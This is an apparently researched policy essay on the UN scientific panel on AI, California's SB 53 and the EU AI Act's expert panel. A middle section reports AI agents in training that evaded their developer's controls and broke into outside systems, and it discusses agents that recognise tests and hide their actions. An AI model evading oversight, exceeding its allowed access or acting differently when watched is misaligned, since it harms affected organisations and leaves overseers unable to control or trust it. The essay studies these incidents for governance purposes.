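The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divides its findings into seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This probably helped such a varied group to finish quickly. However, the text does not record which members disagreed with what, whereas TEAP, the ozone treaty's technology panel, must record minority views. The omission does little harm where the report cites a study that readers can look up, but it matters more where the panel writes about what governments need, because readers cannot tell how many members objected.

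The panel is most careful when assessing the evidence on jobs. It reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and that research does not yet show how AI will affect labour markets overall.

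The panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and companies' voluntary commitments. It finds that they are fragmented and their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some include no tools for measuring effects, and others track only inputs. For example, the organisers of a training scheme for regulators might count how many people attended without checking whether they could then spot an unsafe model.

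Elsewhere the panel writes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. It is hard to see how the panel could know this unless someone has measured what the existing instruments achieve.

The report ends with examples of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to growth across the economy
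- what AI will do to the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons
- its environmental costs over the whole life of a system
- the effects of its global supply chain, from mining to waste
- how well governance instruments work
- how its effects on individuals add up to effects on society

The gap on governance instruments is the most serious for policy options, because a panel that does not know how well audits or incident reporting work cannot estimate what a law requiring them would achieve. The panel plans a thematic brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness, which could supply some of the missing estimates if enough studies exist.

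### Where the report turns into advice

Section 2.4 of the Preliminary Report concerns national capacity, and section 3.7 concerns governance. Both mix findings with suggestions, often within a paragraph. The table classifies some of their sentences, along with two from the sections on information and democracy:

| Section | What the panel writes | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy | Evidence | Reports a count by a UN agency |
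| 2.4 | National and regional AI safety institutes "may help to build capacity" | Unfinished option | Names an action but gives no cost or expected effect |
| 2.4 | Open-weight models let countries keep sensitive data at home, but users can remove their safeguards | Nearly an option | Gives a benefit and a drawback, but no government action |
| 3.7 | A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuous dialogue | Option that leans towards advice | Praises one venue and gives no drawbacks |
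| 3.7 | A "balanced approach" would combine binding law with softer measures such as standards | Mild recommendation | Implies that any other approach is unbalanced |
| 2.7 | "Legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems | Recommendation | Calls for government action |
| 3.5 | The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work | Recommendation | Calls for a change and ranks it first |

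Most of section 2.4 stays within the mandate. It lists joint doctoral programmes, exchanges of technical staff and cheaper access to computing power as measures that may help. But it does not compare the options, so a minister who could fund only one would not learn whether an AI safety institute is likely to achieve more than sending officials abroad for training.

The UN platform in section 3.7 is a more awkward case. The panel names several alternatives, including the AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes, and dismisses each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It lists no weaknesses of a UN forum, such as slow negotiations or the American government's opposition to global governance of AI. The General Assembly had already created the Global Dialogue, which was due to open five days later. Governments would need to know whether the panel wanted another forum or a longer version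 of the Dialogue.

The panel's most far-reaching advice is on democracy, but the evidence for it is uneven. The panel cites research in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and it describes the erosion of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood as one of several "foundational threats to democratic society". The change it considers most urgent addresses this problem. But its list of gaps includes how individual conversations with AI lead to such effects on society, which it calls "poorly understood". Acting early may still be right, depending on how much risk a government will accept.

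In these sentences, the panel does not tell any particular country to pass a specific law. That keeps the panel close to its mandate but makes its advice hard to use. A legal incentive could be a fine, a tax break or a right to sue, and a government could accept the sentence about incentives without choosing any of them.

The panel had evidence that it could have used to set out policy options for AI in schools. In a randomised experiment with almost a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48%, while a tutoring system that gave hints raised them by 127%. Students who had relied on the chatbot did worse in a later assessment, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. Schools already have to choose how to handle AI, and in a European survey that the panel cites, 38% had rules for it and 16% banned it. The panel could have compared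 the costs of a ban, unrestricted use and approved tutoring tools, and their effects on learning. Instead it concluded that results depend on how the system is designed and governed.

The report's clearest comparison is of how openly developers release their models. A table shows that developers have the most power to prevent misuse when they keep a model private, though the panel considers even that insufficient, and almost none when they publish its weights (the numbers that make it work). The table lists the tradeoffs but does not recommend an option. These choices are mainly for companies to make, so a government would also need to know which ones it could influence, for instance by requiring safety tests before release or by paying for open models in local languages.

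### A brief on one incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing evaded its controls and compromised some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

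On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. It concluded that more capable systems can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

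The brief keeps closer to the mandate than parts of the annual report do. The panel says the brief makes no recommendations and reviews methods from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options. One reason to consider such methods is that no single company or country sees enough AI failures to spot every pattern. Shared incident reports could show that faults which seem isolated to each company are part of a pattern.

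The brief's passage on civil liability, which lets people sue for harm, is close to a proper policy option. It describes liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity pay some of the costs. It adds that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover. A legislator drafting a liability bill could use these as a list of problems to solve.

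The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is less restrained. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, says in it that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and the panel says that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". A UN News story that Global Issues (2026) republished had the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*. UN News thus turned the panel's options into an appeal on the day the panel published them, partly because of the panel's own press release. UN News had also described the July report as offering evidence and "options", while the panel itself mostly called it an evidence base.

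Lu was right to warn that practices from other industries may not be enough. When an aircraft part fails, engineers can test identical parts and expect them to fail in much the same way. An AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently, so regulators learn less when it passes. They would need to estimate how much less useful options borrowed from aviation are for AI agents, and there may not yet have been enough incidents to do that.

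### Two months or four

The panel published the brief exactly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, about half the time between its first meeting and its annual report. Neither text needed government approval, and the panel's findings are not subject to UN review.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version". It will post corrected versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. This makes sense because investigators are still studying the incident, but a ministry that quotes the brief will need to note which version it used.

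Annual reports receive more scrutiny than briefs, but this one needed more checking. Its executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60%, measured from 1940 and only for the United States. A minister who read only the summary might mistake an American estimate for a global one. The mistake does not affect the report's main conclusions, but a similar mistake in the cost of a policy option could change which one a government chose.

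### From Geneva to New York

Governments first discussed the Preliminary Report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after its release. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page scheduled a one-hour presentation by the panel. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, so delegates could also question them informally, but such conversations are seldom recorded.

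CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants at the Global Dialogue. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the meeting with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that many states had been eager to "finally have a say" in AI governance, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's report, citing the UN's trade and development agency, had found that 118 countries were not engaged in the main international discussions on AI.

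The overlap between the panel's report and the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue is weak evidence that the report shaped the meeting. According to CADE, the summary repeatedly mentioned capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, international cooperation, and divides between countries. The report covers all of these subjects, but UN members had discussed many of the same concerns before the panel existed, and the Dialogue's programme already included a session on AI divides. A specific idea that appeared first in the report and then in the summary would be better evidence.

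The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged leaders to use the panel's evidence to act "together, and without delay", according to the panel's July press release. Scientists normally supply the findings and political figures call for action. But Guterres had no list of options to cite, so his appeal did not specify what leaders should do.

The September brief reached New York during the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches, two days before the Security Council discussed AI. Bengio attended that meeting, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies alone could not make the decisions about powerful AI. Arete News (2026) reported that governments and technology leaders accepted the need for testing and oversight but disagreed about who should set the rules. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's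 Center on International Cooperation, found no consensus on the risks or the necessary safeguards either. The United States still opposed global governance of AI at the Council meeting, so the brief did not visibly change the position of the country where the incident began.

A few days later the UN's trade and development agency disclosed that OpenAI had told it about a "rogue AI model". The model had targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June, without disrupting the service or exposing confidential information. The agency called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News. Lu had mentioned that practice, among others, a week earlier, but being targeted gave the agency reason enough to want a reporting law. The agency is also a UN body, so its statement does not count as uptake by a state.

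One national body, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, took up the brief directly. On 3 October 2026 it published *When AI Agents Cross the Line*, a long article on what the panel's warning meant for human control and human rights. This is conceptual use, since the commission applied the panel's work to its own field. It is still some way short of a law or a budget, which the commission does not control.

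A national policy based largely on the panel's work would be surprising by December 2026, five months after its first report. Even Britain's net-zero target, backed by an expert committee, took nine months to become law. The panel could be more useful to governments if they asked it specific questions, and it said in its July report that it "stands ready" to take on tasks set by member states. NYU CIC suggests that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue use the panel's work to structure their consultations. The co-chairs could start by asking the panel to compare a few options for one agenda item.

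### Countries that cannot test the models

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the Preliminary Report. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. Most governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

Governments with few officials working on AI may gain the most from policy options. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models itself and advise ministers, so an outside list of options saves Britain some work. A ministry with three officials working on AI might otherwise have to rely on consultants, a company's sales staff or a law copied from elsewhere. The United Nations points out that every member state receives the panel's assessments at the same time, whatever its level of technology.

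A government may understand a policy option and still be unable to carry it out. For example, if testing models properly took 20 specialists at $150,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year. A small country might have to take that money from its hospitals, though a large one could easily afford it. Ten small countries could share one team for $300,000 each per year. The panel mentions regional AI safety institutes, but without cost estimates like these, a finance minister cannot tell whether one would be affordable.

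Funding alone would not make every test possible. Some tests require access to a model's internal workings, and for closed models the company usually decides who gets it. A company that earns billions of dollars in Europe has a much stronger reason to cooperate with European regulators than with a country that accounts for a tiny share of its sales.

Other options need far less expertise. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry there could refuse to buy a translation tool until local doctors had checked it on a few hundred typical sentences. The ministry would need bilingual staff and a purchasing rule, but it would not need an AI laboratory.

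The panel's health examples show why such practical details matter. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening saved people's sight because an existing care network could treat those who needed it. A policy option also depends on people and institutions. The panel could state the staff, legal powers and access to models that each option requires, so that a government could rule out the ones it could not carry out.

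### Is the panel independent, and of whom?

The panel's July press release describes its members as independent of "any government, company or institution". Four of them work mainly for large American technology firms. They can give honest advice about the industry, but they are not independent of their employers. The list of members at the front of the Preliminary Report gives their countries but not their employers.

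The panel replies that members serve in a personal capacity and that its UN secretariat does not direct the science. Four people also cannot control a consensus of 40. These points are reasonable, but readers have to trust the panel's description of itself. One company employee could still strongly influence a passage that only a few members draft. TEAP has had industry experts for decades and publishes their interests. The AI panel could include similar declarations in each report, along with any recusals.

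Critics have paid less attention to the panel's ties to the UN. The panel says its starting premise is that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN platform promising and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General may help poorer countries. The Secretary-General also proposed the panel's members, and a UN envoy coordinates its secretariat. These ties do not show that the UN influenced the text, but they are a good reason for the panel to set out the drawbacks of UN proposals as fully as those of other proposals.

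*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the September brief. Virginia Dignum works at the Umeå lab that had wanted the panel to make recommendations. The three object to the brief's choice and framing of the incident, its emphasis on technical solutions, and the panel's opacity. They argue that the system did what the company had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving it a fixed goal and weak limits. They want the law to hold companies liable, which would not depend on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

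Tucker and colleagues also object to descriptions that give AI agents human motives, such as a passage about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The brief includes a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which it attributes to companies' "deliberate" choices about training and access. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel applies this caution inconsistently.

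The framing can influence which options a government considers. Officials who think the model was the problem may fund alignment research, while those who blame the company are more likely to inspect its security or make it pay for damage. The panel's press release partly supports both readings, because it describes the immediate lesson as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices.

Their case for liability as a complete answer is weaker. Liability can deter carelessness, but victims can sue only after they have been harmed and know who harmed them. The owners of the statistics website, for example, learned the source from OpenAI. Liability also doesn't solve the technical problem, because even a careful company would need to know whether its tests can detect a model that hides what it is doing. Governments could sensibly pursue both approaches, and a better brief would have compared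 them at similar length.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio also objects that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Later in the report, it does discuss the makers, and reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about data and safeguards. The omission is limited to the definition, but definitions are among the easiest parts of a report to copy into law. A law that used this one would still have to specify which company must test the systems, report their failures or pay for the harm they cause.

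The panel also relies on evidence from the companies whose power it warns about. It writes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Yet its account of how well new models find software flaws draws on reports by Anthropic, which developed one of the models, and Mozilla, which used it. For the September brief, METR's investigation provided a check on the two companies' disclosures, but many of the relevant records belong to the companies.

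The panel can reply that it must use the best available evidence and that it openly describes the problem. Leaving out company data would make its reports less accurate about the newest models, but the panel could mark the findings that rest mainly on a company's own account, to warn governments that plan to base rules on them. The panel cannot demand the missing records, so better evidence will depend on national laws that require companies to disclose them.

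## Expert advice behind AI law in California and the European Union

California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Three months earlier, experts working for Governor Gavin Newsom had published principles for regulating the most advanced models, and the bill's supporters presented it as a way to carry out those principles. The legislature's records show how much of the advice reached the statute and, unusually, why lawmakers removed some of it from the bill.

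### A veto and a request for evidence

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced an earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, report incidents and undergo annual outside audits, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

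Wiener amended the bill heavily that August on industry advice, according to Bustamante, who followed it for a European legal newsletter. The tech industry still lobbied intensely against it, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Several of California's members of Congress also publicly opposed it. The Assembly nevertheless passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate 30 to 9.

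Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing in his message to the Senate that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger (Newsom, 2024). Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, while the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

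According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced the same day that leading researchers would help the state develop guardrails, starting with an empirical analysis of where the most advanced models were heading. Three people led the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, who had co-written Suleyman's 2023 proposal for an international AI panel.

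Newsom's choice of advisers mattered because they would shape the next bill. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI start-up, and Cuéllar has sat on the board of another AI company. But the experts who reviewed their draft included Bengio, who had supported the bill. The legislature, which had passed SB 1047 by large majorities, did not choose the group's leaders or set the question they were asked.

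### Eight principles and no bill

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, state that the text "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". They offer eight principles instead. In short, policymakers should:

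- balance AI's benefits against its material risks
- use many kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical cases as well as observed harms
- act early, because first choices about a technology are hard to reverse
- give companies incentives to be open about their safety practices
- require more transparency, and verify what companies disclose
- protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators
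- collect reports of harm after release
- match the threshold for who is covered to the purpose of the rule

Most of these recommendations are broad. A legislator could agree that a law should balance benefits and risks and still vote either way on almost any bill. This breadth made the principles easy to endorse and probably helped the leaders stay out of the argument over SB 1047.

The chapters behind the principles are more specific, and the one on thresholds comes close to setting out policy options. It compares four ways to decide whom a law covers: the size of the developer, the resources used to build the model (such as computing power), the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, and its reach in society. The criteria are how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can estimate computing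 power before training starts, but it is a weak predictor of risk. Tests of dangerous abilities track risk better, but they can be run only once the model exists, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

Bommasani and colleagues then go beyond listing options. They advise against using computing power alone and suggest it as a cheap first filter at most. They also argue that incident reporting would cost relatively little, but they do not estimate the cost for California. The legislature's staff later did so for an early version of SB 53, which would have sent the reports to the state's Department of Justice. The department expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year.

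The experts took their account of AI's abilities and risks largely from the first International AI Safety Report, and added newer evidence before the final version. For example, they cited a result in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

### What reached the statute

The full text of the law is on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Set beside the experts' advice, it looks like this:

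| Subject | Advice, June 2025 | Law, September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies should disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing and how people use their models | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Partly adopted |
| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers state how far they used outside evaluators | Mostly dropped |
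| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangerous conduct that breaks no law | Covers dangerous conduct, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Adopted in part, then narrowed |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, and members of the public may report | Adopted, with a very narrow definition |
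| Thresholds | Do not rely on computing power alone; be wary of general measures of company size; make updates possible | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue decides who has the heavier duties | Mostly not followed |

The law goes beyond disclosure in one respect, because it allows penalties for large developers that break their own published frameworks. But each company still writes its own framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year.

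The law does not require companies to report how people use their models after release, the subject on which developers scored worst in a transparency index the experts relied on, averaging 15%. Lawmakers also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

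**Third-party assessment.** In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual independent audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. An auditor would have checked whether each company had followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General, as the earlier versions on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), presents the audits as a way to carry out the experts' advice. By September the bill no longer included them.

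The experts' sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The legislature repeated that sentence almost exactly in the law's opening findings but left out the evaluations. The final text also gives no legal protection to independent researchers, whom companies can ban from their platforms for testing a model's safeguards.

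Existing whistleblower laws in many places mainly protect people who report illegal acts. The experts pointed out that a company could do something dangerous without breaking any law, such as releasing a model against its own safety policy. SB 53 deals with this by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and the new protections would not cover a contractor who tested the model.

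The law follows the advice most closely on incident reporting. Developers must report incidents, the public may do so voluntarily, and the state must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

The experts had wanted a tightly defined set of harms so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials. Lawmakers first wrote a fairly broad list and then cut it back. The July text required developers to report any theft of their models' weights, while the final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. If no such harm followed, an incident like the one in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic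 risk. The law therefore leaves out many near misses, which is a serious gap because they are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

California's law covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The experts had warned that better algorithms can quickly make a computing-power threshold outdated, and that measures of company size could miss a small but influential developer such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They accepted that exempting small businesses could make sense if the aim was to help start-ups, which was one of the legislature's aims.

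Updating the thresholds also became harder. The July version of the bill let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, but the legislature does not have to respond to them and can act on them only by passing another bill.

### Did the report cause the law?

The order of events is the strongest evidence that the experts' report influenced SB 53. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, when it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added provisions on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. The amended bill also directed officials to consider how early a developer could know that it was covered, how simple the definition was,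 and whether outsiders could verify it. These closely match the three questions in the experts' chapter on thresholds.

That chapter's influence on the law is easier to recognize than that of the broad principles, although lawmakers made a choice it had advised against. The legislature kept the experts' ways of comparing thresholds as a guide for future updates. Policy options can therefore be useful even when a government rejects the one that experts prefer.

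But most of SB 53's main ideas predated the experts' report. SB 1047 had contained safety protocols, audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the experts had published a draft, and said he was closely monitoring their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, credits a years-long campaign. Leading companies had also begun to publish safety frameworks before California required them.

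Everyone involved had a reason to emphasise the report. Senator Scott Wiener's office's *What They Are Saying*, published while the bill awaited the governor's decision, says the bill enacts the experts' recommendations. This was a sensible way to win over a governor who had vetoed the previous bill and commissioned the report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the sponsors match passages from the report to parts of the bill. The letter still describes the Attorney General's power over thresholds, although lawmakers had removed that power by then.

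Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. In its press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office says the law responds to the report's recommendations. In the same release, the three leaders say more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

The evidence that company objections weakened the bill is more direct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It says they dropped the audits, removed contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. A company with $300 million in revenue would have faced the full duties under the July version but does not now.

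Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had demanded changes to the bill, but Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association that opposed the bill, wanted thresholds based on what a model can do and where people use it, which resembles the experts' preference. Lawmakers instead raised the revenue limit, which was easier to write and exempted more companies.

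The report influenced which parts of SB 1047 could return, though it probably was not the source of the law's main provisions. Disclosure and incident reporting fitted the experts' principle of "trust but verify", and Newsom could sign them into law without reversing his veto. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models did not return. Wiener would almost certainly have tried again without the report, since he had already introduced SB 53, but it is less clear that Newsom would have signed the result.

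### Can asking for evidence delay action?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set the standard of proof too high. They also pointed out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A critic could apply this common criticism of evidence-based policy to California, where Newsom vetoed one bill, asked for evidence and signed a weaker bill a year later.

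In July 2025, the three leaders and several of the report's writers joined other AI researchers in arguing more broadly for evidence-based policy, which they said should draw on science and also speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. Some defences would not involve regulating AI, such as a government worried about AI-designed biological weapons also tightening controls on companies that sell the materials needed to make them.

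The experts would judge AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. A chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little risk. SB 53 uses a version of this test, because it excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. The test is useful for individual facts, but it can understate the risk when a model helps a novice combine hundreds of public facts and correct mistakes along the way.

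Bommasani and colleagues accept the historical criticism. They cite the same examples of tobacco and oil companies, and blame firms that kept their own findings from the public. They reply that evidence includes theory, simulation and comparison with earlier technologies, and that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They add that where evidence is missing, a government can pass rules that produce it instead of waiting.

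This answer works well for disclosure and incident reporting rules, which impose a fairly light burden and help a government learn something even if the risk turns out to be small. It is weaker for more burdensome measures, such as stopping the release of a model, because the researchers do not say how much evidence would justify one. They suggest that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive could agree in advance on what to do if it does, but leave most of that work for later.

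Under SB 53, California will collect better evidence without having decided what evidence would make it act. Companies must describe the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, but they choose those thresholds themselves, and the law gives the state no power to block the release of a model that crosses one. Experts could help by setting out a few possible triggers and responses, along with the consequences of a false alarm and a missed danger for each.

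The criticism also applies to how politicians use experts. Newsom chose to delay the law until the report was done, when he could have signed SB 1047 and asked the group how to improve it. The delay had some benefit, since SB 53 passed with much less opposition and its supporters could cite experts the governor had chosen. Whether that was worth a year without rules depends on how likely a serious accident was then, which nobody could estimate well.

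### The EU's panel can raise an alarm

The European Union gave its experts a narrower task with more direct legal consequences. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission selects them, and they may not have ties to AI providers. They advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, on how to test models and which ones pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

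The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has extra duties, including to assess and reduce the risk. Because that figure will miss some dangerous models, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert". This works in four steps:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
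2. It sends the AI Office a written alert that identifies the provider and gives the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then demand documents from the developer or test the model.
4. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

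Suppose a company trains a model with half the EU's threshold of computing power, and the model proves unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. The panel could alert the Commission, which could decide that the model poses a systemic risk even though it is below the threshold. In California, a developer that stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53 until lawmakers changed the definition. The EU's method therefore fits the Californian experts' advice on thresholds better than California's law does. The experts' report mentions the alerts as a way to keep up with fast-moving science.

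Unlike a list of policy options, an alert concerns one model and does not compare possible laws or estimate what each would cost. The panel's role is close to that of the science arbiter in Pielke's scheme, who answers a factual question for a decision maker, although the panel can raise the question itself. European lawmakers had already written the possible responses into the Act, which makes alerts much easier to use because officials know which powers are available. But the panel has no formal way to say that the Act lacks a power it should include.

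The Commission does not have to act on an alert. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the response of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, to the draft rules for the panel, proposed that the AI Office publish a summary of its decision each time. This would be a modest version of the British duty to respond. The summaries would let outsiders see whether the Commission had ignored a warning, and could leave out technical details to protect trade secrets.

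The Future of Life Institute also objected that the draft required more than a simple majority of the panel (31 members if all 60 seats are filled) to approve an alert. It argued that a higher bar was unnecessary because an alert does not automatically lead to any measure against a model. A simple majority seems better because the Commission can reject a weak alert but cannot consider one that the panel never sends, although a divided panel might damage a company's reputation with a weak case.

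Alerts will also depend on what information the experts can get. The Act lets the Commission request information from a developer on the panel's behalf if the panel gives good reasons. But the experts would often need to suspect a problem before they could justify a request, so they may have to start with published tests, news of incidents or tips from researchers.

The panel had little chance to prove itself by late 2026. The Commission set the panel's rules in March 2025 and invited applications that summer, but the Act's provisions on alerts and on investigating models took effect only on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to show whether alerts help find dangerous models that a threshold misses, or whether the Commission takes the alerts seriously.

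### Experts in the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law like either of these. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

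All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Technical experts would therefore have a substantial role, but mainly in judging particular models for the regulator. That role is closer to issuing the EU's alerts than to writing the Californian report, and the stakes would be higher because an unfavorable evaluation could stop a release.

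An evaluator can report that a model helps novices make a weapon, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much and whether to restrict, delay or ban the model. Evaluations alone would not give the new regulator a comparison of those responses or require it to explain why it rejected scientific advice. Congress could add both to any of the bills, for example by having independent scientists set out the options before the regulator sets a threshold and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for the one it chooses.
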